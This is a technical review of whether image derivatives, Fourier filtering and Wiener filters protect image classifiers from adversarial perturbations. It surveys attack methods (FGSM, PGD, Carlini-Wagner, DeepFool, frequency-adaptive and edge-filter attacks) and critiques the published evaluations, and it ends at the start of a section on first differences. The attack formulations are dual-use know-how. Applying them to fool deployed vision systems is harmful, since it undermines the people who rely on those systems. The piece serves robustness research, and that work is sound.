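# Image derivatives, Fourier filtering and Wiener filters as defences against adversarial images

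## Adversarial images, filters and threat models

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small change computed to make an image classifier mislabel it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, misclassify pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

One family of defences cleans the image before the classifier receives it. This literature borrows three tools that engineers used to remove unwanted signal from images long before neural networks classified them. Image derivatives replace pixel values with differences between neighbouring pixels. Fourier filters weaken chosen rates of variation across the image. The Wiener filter estimates a clean image from a noisy one by weighing the power of the signal against the power of the noise. Each is a fixed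 operation, here called the transform, that runs on every image, attacked or not.

### Classifier, loss and budget

The classifier $f$ is a neural network that takes an image $x$, a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one raw score (a logit) per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on an image whose true class is $y$. It is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

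The adversarial perturbation is the change $r$ for which $f$ labels $x + r$ wrongly although $r$ is small. Two measures of size dominate:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. A budget $\epsilon$ caps one of these norms. Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range. Papers often write 8/255 as 0.031.

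An L-infinity budget does not limit how many values change. With a budget of 8/255, if all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image change by the full amount, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 1.74. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, it is about 12.2. An L2 budget therefore means little without the image size, which is one reason *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) divides the L2 norm of the perturbation by that of the image.

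*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes affect a network. If a unit in the network computes $w \cdot x$, the perturbation $r$ adds $w \cdot r$. An attacker who sets each $r_i$ to $\epsilon$ times the sign of $w_i$ raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights and $n$ is the number of pixels. This increase grows with the number of pixels, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$.

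Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because its signs match those of the weights only about half the time and the contributions mostly cancel. In the same paper, a network trained on handwritten digits with a random $\pm\epsilon$ added to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial images, against 89.4% for an ordinary network. This result matters for noise filters because robustness to noise gave almost no robustness to a computed perturbation of the same size.

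### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies the weighted-sum argument to a whole network in one step:

$$r = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and every pixel moves the full distance in that direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if the step took it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Many papers use a closely related attack called iterative FGSM or the basic iterative method.

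The Carlini-Wagner attack works the other way round. Instead of fixing a budget and raising the loss, it searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$, by minimising

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+r) - Z_t(x+r),\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, $c$ balances the two terms, and a larger $\kappa$ demands a more confident error.

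DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for a minimal perturbation. It treats the network as linear near the current image, moves the image to the nearest decision boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. On two networks that classify large photographs, its perturbations were roughly an order of magnitude smaller than FGSM's.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no hand-tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one is a minimal-perturbation attack called FAB, and one is Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because PGD with a fixed step size can fail and make a classifier look more robust than it is. They tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack and nearly always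 measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. They propose it as a minimum test for new defences.

Researchers use FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under attack at a stated perturbation budget. Clean accuracy is the share classified correctly without an attack, with any transform still applied. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might find perturbations that the one used missed.

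Minimal-perturbation attacks need extra care when the defence is a filter, because almost any disturbance might carry their images back to the correct side of the decision boundary. DeepFool lengthens its final perturbation by only 2% to end just past the boundary, and a Carlini-Wagner image with $\kappa = 0$ also lies close to it. Guo and colleagues multiply their Carlini-Wagner perturbations by a constant to strengthen them, and undoing only the unscaled ones is weak evidence that a filter works.

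### Attackers who know and attackers who do not

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker may aim for any error (an untargeted attack) or for a specific wrong class (a targeted attack). The perturbation budget defines the attacker's capability. Most of the difficulty with transform-based defences comes from the assumptions about what the attacker knows.

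If $g$ is the transform, the defended system computes $f(g(x))$. In a defence-unaware attack, the attacker computes $r$ using $f$ alone, and the defender then applies $g$ to the adversarial image. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker computes $r$ using $f$ and $g$ together, and so accounts for how the transform will change the perturbation.

The usual labels don't always show which of these a paper used. In Guo and colleagues and in *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018), "grey-box" means that the attacker has the classifier's weights or gradients but is unaware of the defence. "White-box" ought to mean full knowledge of both, as it does in the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020). But FGSM and PGD are also called white-box algorithms because they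 need the classifier's gradient, so a "white-box PGD" result can come from attacking the bare network and filtering the images afterwards, which is still a defence-unaware test. The same is true of AutoAttack. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no gradients of the target and often computes the perturbation on a substitute network, because adversarial images tend to fool more than one classifier.

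Guo and colleagues tested two transforms on photographs. Total variation minimisation rebuilds the simplest image consistent with a random subset of the pixels, and image quilting reassembles the picture from patches of clean images. Against attacks made without knowledge of the defence, these transforms let an unmodified network classify 30–40% of adversarial images correctly, where the highest accuracy that could be expected was 76%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the same defence with knowledge of it and reported an accuracy of 0%. The two papers measure their perturbation budgets differently, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. Still, the 0% result makes it hard to treat the earlier 30–40% as evidence of security.

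Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying a defence-unaware attacker, one who does not know of the defence, and call surviving such an attacker a bare minimum. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a designer should assume that the adversary knows the algorithm and keep secret only something easy to replace, such as a key or fresh randomness. A fixed filter has no random part to keep secret.

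Defence-aware evaluations vary in thoroughness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive attacks. It concluded that such attacks cannot be automated, because each must be fitted to a particular defence.

### Test-time transforms and retraining

A defender can add $g$ in front of a classifier trained only on ordinary images. This takes little compute, and Shaham and colleagues do it with public networks whose weights they leave unchanged. However, the classifier's clean accuracy may fall simply because it was not trained on filtered images. The alternative is retraining, which means training or fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images so that it learns to use whatever information the transform leaves.

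Retraining also changes how to interpret an attack result, because it produces new weights. When Guo and colleagues test networks trained on transformed images, they first use adversarial images computed on the old network, and rightly call that setting black-box. Any gain over transforming images only at test time could then arise because the network has learned to classify transformed images or because the attack was computed on a different network. Guo and colleagues run a separate experiment in which the attacker has the retrained weights.

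Retraining in this sense is different from adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues state the aim of adversarial training as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r \in S} L(\theta, x + r, y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the perturbations within budget. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Retraining on filtered images has no inner maximum, so nothing in it prepares the network for a worst case.

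### Images as sums of waves

Two of the three transforms are easiest to understand in terms of frequency, and the third has a simple description there too. Take a signal of $N$ pixels in a row. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites it exactly as a sum of waves, with one coefficient for each frequency $k$:

$$X[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / N}.$$

Four pixels are enough to show what this does. The constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) has coefficients (4, 0, 0, 0) and lies wholly at frequency zero. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) has coefficients (0, 0, 4, 0) and lies wholly at $k = 2$, the highest frequency that four pixels can hold, since no wave on a pixel grid can turn over faster than once every two pixels. (The last coefficient, $k = 3$, belongs to the same frequency as $k = 1$.)

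Each coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave and its phase gives the position of the crests. Shifting the alternating signal by one pixel gives (−1, 1, −1, 1), with coefficients (0, 0, −4, 0). The nonzero coefficient still has magnitude 4, but its phase has moved by half a turn. Shifting any whole picture, with wrap-around at its borders, likewise changes only the phases. If one object moves against its background, the magnitudes generally change too.

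For images the waves run in two directions. Shaham and colleagues give the form that their filter uses, which for an $N_1 \times N_2$ image is

$$X[k_1,k_2] = \sum_{n_1=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{n_2=0}^{N_2-1} x[n_1,n_2]\, e^{-2\pi i (k_1 n_1/N_1 + k_2 n_2/N_2)}.$$

For a colour image, software normally computes this once per colour channel. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as shading across a wall, and high frequencies carry fine texture, sharp edges and grain.

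Convolution is the operation behind most simple filters. It replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere:

$$(h * x)[n] = \sum_m h[m]\, x[n-m],$$

with indices that wrap round at the border. Put a pure wave $e^{2\pi i k n/N}$ in for $x$ and the same wave comes out, multiplied by $H[k] = \sum_m h[m] e^{-2\pi i k m/N}$, which is the DFT of the weights. So a convolution cannot create new frequencies. It only rescales and shifts the waves already present, and the multiplier $H[k]$ is the filter's gain at that frequency. Averaging each pixel with its left-hand neighbour, for example, leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) as it was and turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into zeros. Its gain is 1 at the bottom of the range and 0 at the top, which makes it a low-pass filter. One can equally well compute the DFT, multiply by chosen gains and transform back.

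Parseval's identity connects all this with the budget:

$$\sum_n |x[n]|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |X[k]|^2.$$

For the alternating signal both sides equal 4. An L2 budget therefore caps a perturbation's total energy across all frequencies, and a filter whose gains never exceed 1 in magnitude cannot increase a perturbation's L2 norm. But the budget does not limit how that energy is distributed across frequencies. The perturbations $\epsilon(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $\epsilon(1, -1, 1, -1)$ have the same L-infinity norm, $\epsilon$, and the same L2 norm, $2\epsilon$, yet the averaging filter leaves the first unchanged and removes the second.

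### What the defender needs

The defender wants a transform that meets two conditions:

$$g(x) \approx x \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x + r) \approx x.$$

The filter $g$ should leave a clean image $x$ nearly unchanged, so $g(x) \approx x$, and remove a perturbation $r$, so $g(x + r) \approx x$. If $g$ is linear, then $g(x + r) = g(x) + g(r)$, and subtracting the first condition from the second gives $g(r) \approx 0$. The filter can pass the image and block the perturbation only if the two occupy different frequencies. For example, an alternating perturbation of 0.03 changes a flat grey strip from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.53, 0.47, 0.53, 0.47). A filter that averages neighbouring pairs of pixels restores the strip perfectly, but it also turns a clean photograph of faint stripes with the same pixel values into flat grey.

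The attacked image $x + r$ is already close to $x$, within 8/255 at every pixel, yet the classifier still gets it wrong. Any small part of the perturbation that remains after filtering is harmless only if it no longer increases the loss, which pixel distance does not measure. Image derivatives do not meet the first condition, because a map of differences looks nothing like the photograph. They need a retrained classifier, and the first condition is replaced by the requirement that $g(x)$ still holds enough information to identify the object.

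A claim that any of these transforms protects a classifier rests on four premises.

1. The perturbation is separable from image structure. Some property, such as high frequency, must mark it off from what the classifier needs in the picture.
2. The transform removes it. A separable perturbation can still get through if the gains are wrong for it, or if the remnant is enough to cause the error.
3. The attacker cannot adapt. A linear filter offers little help here, since Athalye and colleagues note that when a transform is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through transform and network together is often enough to defeat it.
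4. The classifier keeps its clean accuracy, with or without retraining. A transform that turned every picture into the same grey square would remove all perturbations and fail on this premise alone.

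## Whether adversarial noise can be separated from image structure

Classifiers use the little energy that photographs have at high frequencies, and attackers can put their perturbations at other frequencies. Both facts weaken the first premise, which is usually the claim that perturbations occupy high frequencies, where a photograph has little that a classifier needs.

### Why photographs are mostly low-frequency

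Most objects are much larger than a pixel, and brightness changes slowly across a wall or a cheek, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Suppose two neighbours each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$. Their average has variance $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, and half their difference has variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/2$. If $\rho$ is 0.95, for example, the average accounts for 97.5% of the total variance and the difference for 2.5%. In noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, $\rho$ is 0 and each accounts for half.

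Sharp edges add relatively little fine detail. Apart from the constant term, a row of eight pixels, four at 0.2 followed by four at 0.8, has DFT magnitudes of 1.57 at $k = 1$, 0.65 at $k = 3$, and zero at $k = 2$ and $k = 4$. The slowest wave, $k = 1$, accounts for about 85% of the energy in the variation, even though the row jumps from dark to light in a single step.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found the same concentration in real pictures when they averaged the DFT magnitudes of the validation images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They also trained a network behind a low-pass filter that kept only a 15 × 15 block of frequencies, or 225 of the 1,024 coefficients in each colour channel. Its clean accuracy was 92.35%, compared with 96.26% for an ordinary network.

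Discarding 78% of the coefficients lowers clean accuracy by about four points and would remove 78% of the energy of any noise spread evenly across frequencies. Even in this case, which favours the defender, the L2 norm of the noise would fall only by about half, because the norm is the square root of the energy.

Frequencies with little energy can also carry information that a classifier uses. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on severely filtered photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accuracy exceeded 30% when only low frequencies were left and the pictures looked like globs of colour, and it reached 50% when only high frequencies were left and the pictures were nearly invisible to people. People don't need those faint high-frequency patterns, but training on ordinary photographs does nothing to stop a classifier from using them.

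### The spectrum of a perturbation

To find out which frequencies adversarial perturbations occupy, Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every test image and kept the attacks that succeeded. They subtracted each clean image from its attacked version, computed the DFT of the difference, and averaged the magnitudes at each frequency. They did this for a network trained on ordinary images and for an adversarially trained one.

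For the ordinary network, perturbations had a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do. The caption to the same result describes them as uniformly distributed across frequencies. These descriptions can both be right, because natural images are concentrated in the low frequencies. A low-pass filter would still leave much of an evenly spread perturbation in place, because that part shares the low frequencies with the image.

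For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. So the frequency of an adversarial perturbation depends on the network under attack. Adversarial training probably causes this shift by making the network rely less on fine detail, so that the loss gradient, which PGD follows, has less high-frequency content.

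Another experiment from the paper supports this explanation. Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an L2 norm of 4, and measured the error rate at each frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the very lowest ones. A norm of 4 is more than twice the largest possible under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on images of this size, so the experiment doesn't measure robust accuracy at the usual budget. But the waves were not optimised against the network. If fixed waves cause errors at low and middle frequencies, an attacker who searches there should find errors easily. Yin and colleagues conclude that removing high frequencies should not be expected to give worst-case robustness. *Low Frequency Adversarial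 Perturbation* (2018) carries out such a search, and *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines a form of PGD confined to chosen frequencies.

Other measurements put more weight on high frequencies, partly because of what they measure. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the DFT with real coefficients, on 200 CIFAR-10 images. For each frequency it divides the change that an attack makes by the image's own coefficient:

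$$\mathrm{RCT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\mathrm{DCT}(x'_i) - \mathrm{DCT}(x_i)}{\mathrm{DCT}(x_i)}\right|,$$

where $x_i$ is a clean image, $x'_i$ its attacked version and $N$ the number of images. On this measure, every attack tested changed mostly middle and high frequencies. But the denominator is small at exactly those frequencies. In the eight-pixel row above, a change of 0.05 to every coefficient would be about 1% of the constant term, 3% of the coefficient at $k = 1$ and 8% of the one at $k = 3$. A perfectly flat perturbation would therefore score as a high-frequency one. The budget was also large: 0.15 for FGSM and PGD, nearly five times 8/255.

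Two later papers still disagree about which frequencies contain the perturbation. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that perturbations from common attacks are concentrated at high frequencies, while attacked and clean images match at low and middle ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) uses wavelet packets, which split an image into coarse and fine parts and then split each part again. It finds significant perturbations in the finer components of the low-frequency bands. Its black-box attack combines those components with the low-frequency bands and has an average success rate of 99%. Average spectra describe what particular attacks did to particular networks, so a defender can't assume that other attacks will be limited to the same frequencies.

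### Accuracy as more frequencies pass

An average spectrum also doesn't show which part of a perturbation causes the error. A small component can matter more than a large one if the network is more sensitive to it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* by classifying attacked images after low-pass filtering. They raised the filter's cut-off in steps, each time letting through more of the image and more of the perturbation.

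They compared two kinds of classifier. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18 and VGG-16, pass an image through many layers of small learned filters. Vision transformers, such as ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, divide the image into patches and learn how to combine information from different patches. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same size, 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 steps and AutoAttack, all with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, plus an L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$.

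On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks classified almost none of the PGD images correctly at very low cut-offs, which remove most of any picture. As the cut-off increased, accuracy rose to a peak of around 40%, then fell to 0.0% once all frequencies passed. Extra frequencies make the object easier to recognise but also admit more of the perturbation. Clean images have no perturbation, so accuracy on them kept rising to the network's normal level. The other datasets and attacks gave curves of the same shape.

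Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks, but their results support a weaker claim. At low cut-offs, accuracy is nearly identical on attacked and clean images, as would be expected if filtering had removed the noise. However, accuracy on attacked images never rises much above 40%, so wherever the two match, accuracy on clean images must also be about 40% or lower. No cut-off gave an unmodified convolutional network both good clean accuracy and protection. The attacks were also designed without knowledge of the defence.

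On vision transformers, accuracy was already 10–20 percentage points lower for attacked images than for clean ones at low and middle frequencies, and the gap widened rapidly as higher frequencies were included. Consistent with this, Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, attacked selected frequencies and found that transformers rely more on phase and low-frequency information. A low-pass filter tuned on a convolutional network may therefore leave the harmful part of a perturbation in place when a transformer classifies the image.

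A second experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates the perturbation better because it doesn't blur the picture. They combined the frequencies below a cut-off from an attacked image with those above it from the clean original, then raised the cut-off. The middle and high frequencies of the attacked image caused most of the damage for an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did for an adversarially trained one. This agrees with the shift that Yin and colleagues measured, except that Chen and colleagues found that perturbations against the adversarially trained network still added some high-frequency energy compared with clean images.

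### Two meanings of "high frequency"

Some papers support the premise with a different argument, that adversarial images must be a high-frequency phenomenon because small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. But the frequency in this argument is how rapidly the network's output varies as the whole input image changes, whereas a filter acts on how rapidly brightness varies from one pixel to the next within a single image.

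The two can come apart completely. Consider a toy network with four input pixels and the output

$$f(x) = \sin\big(50(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)\big).$$

Brightening every pixel by 0.01 adds 2 to the argument of the sine, which is almost a third of a full cycle. The output varies very rapidly, but the perturbation $0.01(1, 1, 1, 1)$ has an image frequency of zero, so any filter that preserves brightness will pass it. The network $f(x) = 0.1(x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4)$, by contrast, responds only to the finest stripes that four pixels can hold, but its output changes slowly and steadily as their contrast grows.

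Lin, Ahmadi and Jiang (2019), in *Bandlimiting Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, make an argument about the network's output. They analyse fully connected networks with ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and set negative values to zero. Each unit divides the input space with a flat boundary. Within any region that the boundaries enclose, the network is linear:

$$f(x) = w_m \cdot x \quad \text{for } x \text{ in region } m.$$

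A single layer of 1,000 units acting on 200 inputs can create more than $10^{200}$ regions, so nearly all contain no training example, and training does little to determine the weights $w_m$ there. Lin and colleagues derive the Fourier transform of the whole function and show that very small regions contribute high-frequency components. A random image seldom lands in one of these regions, but an attacker can search for one. Lin and colleagues call such regions the fundamental reason for adversarial vulnerability.

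This explanation competes with the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many small changes add up inside one linear function without crossing any boundary. Lin and colleagues' mechanism is plausible, but counting regions doesn't show that actual adversarial images lie in the tiny ones.

Their defence smooths the output. It replaces the network's score at $x$ with the average over a small ball $C$ of nearby inputs, whose volume is $V_C$:

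$$f_C(x) = \frac{1}{V_C}\int_{x' \in C} f(x - x')\,dx'.$$

This is a convolution over the space of images, so it weakens rapid variation in the network's output. It classifies many slightly different pictures and averages their scores, whereas a blur averages neighbouring pixels in one picture. In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues used 361 pictures per input, made by moving the image in 60 random directions.

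In a test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, PGD reduced the accuracy of a pretrained VGG-16 from 72.5% to 0.1%. Averaging the network's output over a ball around each image restored accuracy to 70.5%, and lowered it by less than one percentage point on clean images. If the network were linear throughout the ball, averaging would have changed nothing, because the average of a linear function over a ball equals its value at the centre. The recovery therefore shows that the network is nonlinear near adversarial images, but not that tiny untrained regions cause the nonlinearity.

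Lin and colleagues computed all these attacks on the undefended network. They also ran stronger versions that pushed the true class out of the network's top five guesses. Averaging usually brought the true class back into the top five, but made it the first guess for only about 32% of PGD images and 50% of DeepFool images. The near-complete recovery in the main experiment thus depended on the attacks stopping soon after the label changed.

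Confusion between the two meanings of "frequency" persists. The abstract of *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* starts from the tendency of networks to learn low-frequency functions more easily, which is about how the output varies with the input. It then concludes that networks are vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations of the image. That conclusion needs another step, because a function can vary rapidly in response to smooth changes in an image. Lin and colleagues' theory, even if correct, gives no reason to expect a Fourier filter to remove adversarial perturbations.

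### Detection from the spectrum

Detectors, which try to tell attacked images from clean ones, provide better evidence that adversarial noise can be separated from image structure. If a simple detector succeeds using only the Fourier spectrum, the perturbation must change the spectrum in some regular way.

Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, attacked a VGG-16 network and kept each successful adversarial image with its clean original, which gave about 8,000 pairs for CIFAR-10. They computed the DFT of each colour channel, discarded the phases, and trained a logistic regression on the magnitudes. Logistic regression is little more than a weighted sum with a threshold, so high accuracy would mean that the attacks leave a simple trace in the magnitudes.

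Shah, Raval and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples*, gave a small neural network each image's Fourier magnitudes, its Fourier phases, and a map of local entropy, which measures how random the pixels are in each neighbourhood. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 299 × 299 pixels. The tests for both detectors used equal numbers of clean and attacked images or a similar two-way choice, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

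| Detection accuracy (%) | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 59.0 | 54.7 |
| Harder and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 58.6 | 54.1 |
| Shah and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 72.6 | 62.6 |
| Shah and colleagues, ImageNet | 98.8 | 96.7 | 51.8 | 50.7 |

Shah and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in accuracy from 99% for FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 to 50% for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. That comparison changes both the attack and the dataset, but their table shows the two effects separately, and the attack matters more. Moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet lowers accuracy by less than three points for FGSM and PGD, while moving from FGSM to Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 lowers it by 37. For the two minimal-perturbation attacks, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the larger ImageNet images lower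 accuracy further, to about 50%.

The obvious explanation is the size of the perturbations. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 0.03, and the minimal-perturbation attacks needed far less. On ten ImageNet samples, Shah and colleagues measured a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.6 decibels for FGSM and 51.1 for both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which means the last two typically changed pixels about ten times less. The detectors respond to strong perturbations and miss weak ones, so their success with FGSM is little evidence that they can detect adversarial perturbations in general.

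Fixed-budget attacks leave a consistent trace, in that a detector Harder and colleagues trained on FGSM, PGD or the basic iterative method also recognised the other two. They also trained detectors on separate frequency bands and measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked image above a random clean one. For the basic iterative method on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 53.8% for the band from 0 to 8 and 59.0% for the band from 24 to 32, but 98.0% and 98.5% for the two bands between them. They conclude that adversarial attacks are a mid-frequency issue.

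That conclusion may rest on a misreading of the numbers. The DFT of a 32-pixel row has 32 coefficients but only 17 distinct frequencies, because the second half mirrors the first. Coefficient 31 has the same frequency as coefficient 1, and coefficient 16 has the highest frequency. If the bands are ranges of coefficients in standard order, the two outer bands both hold low frequencies and the two inner ones hold the highest. The near-equal scores within each pair fit this interpretation, as does the paper's remark that the differences appear particularly at high frequencies. Harder and colleagues don't specify the order they used, so the result is weak evidence for a mid-frequency account.

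A detector can tell that an image has probably been altered from one statistic that differs between clean and attacked images, such as unusually large wave magnitudes at some frequency. To restore the image, a filter would also need the phase of the extra part of each wave in order to subtract it. When Harder and colleagues trained their detector on phases alone, accuracy ranged from 50.5% to 52.8% across five attacks.

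Harder and colleagues improved detection of the minimal-perturbation attacks by also using the network's internal responses. On CIFAR-10, the phases of these responses gave 86.1% for DeepFool and 86.8% for Carlini-Wagner. A transform that runs before the classifier can't use these responses, because they arise inside it. Harder and colleagues left open the question of attacks that take the detector into account.

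A perturbation may still be removable even if a detector misses it. Shah and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct images, to turn attacked ImageNet pictures back into clean ones. When the autoencoder also received all three descriptions as input, Inception v3 correctly classified 72.1% of the restored DeepFool images and 69.2% of the restored Carlini-Wagner images, although their detector had barely beaten guessing on both attacks. Unlike a fixed filter, the autoencoder learned from examples of the same four attacks. The attackers also didn't know about the autoencoder.

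### Perturbations built from the image

Some perturbations have a distinctive spectrum. For example, certain attacks on segmentation networks, which label every pixel, produce perturbations with a regular grid pattern. An attacker can also try to avoid a distinctive spectrum by making the perturbation follow the image.

Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published such a method, Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation (IFAP), in December 2025. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP computes a perturbation from the network's gradients and then reshapes it in the DCT domain. The spectrum of the attacked image determines how strong the perturbation can be at each frequency, whereas earlier frequency-aware attacks used a fixed mask for every image.

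The ideal version of this attack defeats the premise by simple algebra. Suppose the perturbation's magnitude at every frequency is the same fraction $c$ of the image's magnitude, so that $|R[k]| = c\,|X[k]|$. A filter with gain $H[k]$ multiplies both, and the ratio afterwards is

$$\frac{|H[k]\,R[k]|}{|H[k]\,X[k]|} = c$$

wherever the filter lets anything through. No choice of gains improves the balance at any frequency. Because the ratio of signal power to noise power is constant, a Wiener filter would have the same gain everywhere and would only fade the picture. The attacker, meanwhile, can still choose the phase of each wave.

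Doshisha University reports that IFAP had high attack success in tests on house numbers, general objects and textures, and that it resisted JPEG compression and blurring better than other attacks did. Its announcement gives no success rates or perturbation budgets. The budget matters because an IFAP perturbation might need to be larger than a PGD perturbation to cause the same error. IFAP follows the photograph's spectrum, which puts most of the perturbation's energy at low frequencies, and Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are least sensitive at the very lowest frequencies.

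In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) build the perturbation from the image's edges. They reason that an edge detector might serve as a crude substitute for the gradient that attacks use, because maps of the pixels most important to a classifier often look like edge maps and, under certain conditions, equal that gradient. Their simplest attack subtracts a multiple of the image's edges from the image and needs no access to the classifier.

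A stronger version learns a small convolution filter $h$ and adds the filtered image to the original, giving $x + h * x$. Warnecke and Rieck chose the filter's weights to raise the classifier's loss over a set of images, with a penalty on large weights. One of their filters has a weight of −1 at its centre, about 0.8 at each of the four positions directly above, below and beside it, and about −0.53 at each corner.

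This filter resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, an edge-detection filter. Its weights nearly cancel, so its gain on a flat area is about 0.1. Its gain is about 1.1 on the finest vertical or horizontal stripes and −6.3 on the finest checkerboard pattern. Almost all of the perturbation therefore falls on edges and texture.

Warnecke and Rieck optimised their filters on 5,000 ImageNet-style photographs and tested them on another 5,000, using VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. They report success rates between 30% and 80% for 3 × 3 filters in their abstract, and 45% to 94% in their introduction. The perturbations are large by the standards of this field. Warnecke and Rieck report a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, and at 20 the typical pixel change is a tenth of the full range, about three times a budget of 8/255. They present the method as a lower bound on what an attacker can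 achieve and accept that it can't compete with full optimisation.

Even so, it is an awkward case for a defence based on image derivatives. Let $H[k]$ be the gain of the attacker's filter and $D[k]$ the gain of a derivative filter. Before any clipping of pixel values, the derivative of the attacked image at frequency $k$ is

$$D[k]\,(1 + H[k])\,X[k].$$

This perturbation is the derivative of the clean image with its frequencies reweighted. It contains only frequencies already in the image, and it is strongest in the fine detail that a derivative filter emphasises. A low-pass filter would remove more of the perturbation, but it would also remove the fine detail that the attacker used to make it.

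## Image derivatives and edge maps

Taking differences between neighbouring pixels strengthens the finest detail, including fine adversarial noise. Any protection therefore has to come from the smoothing and thresholding that turn a derivative image into an edge map.

### The first difference

The simplest derivative of a row of pixels is the first difference:

$$d[n] = x[n] - x[n-1].$$

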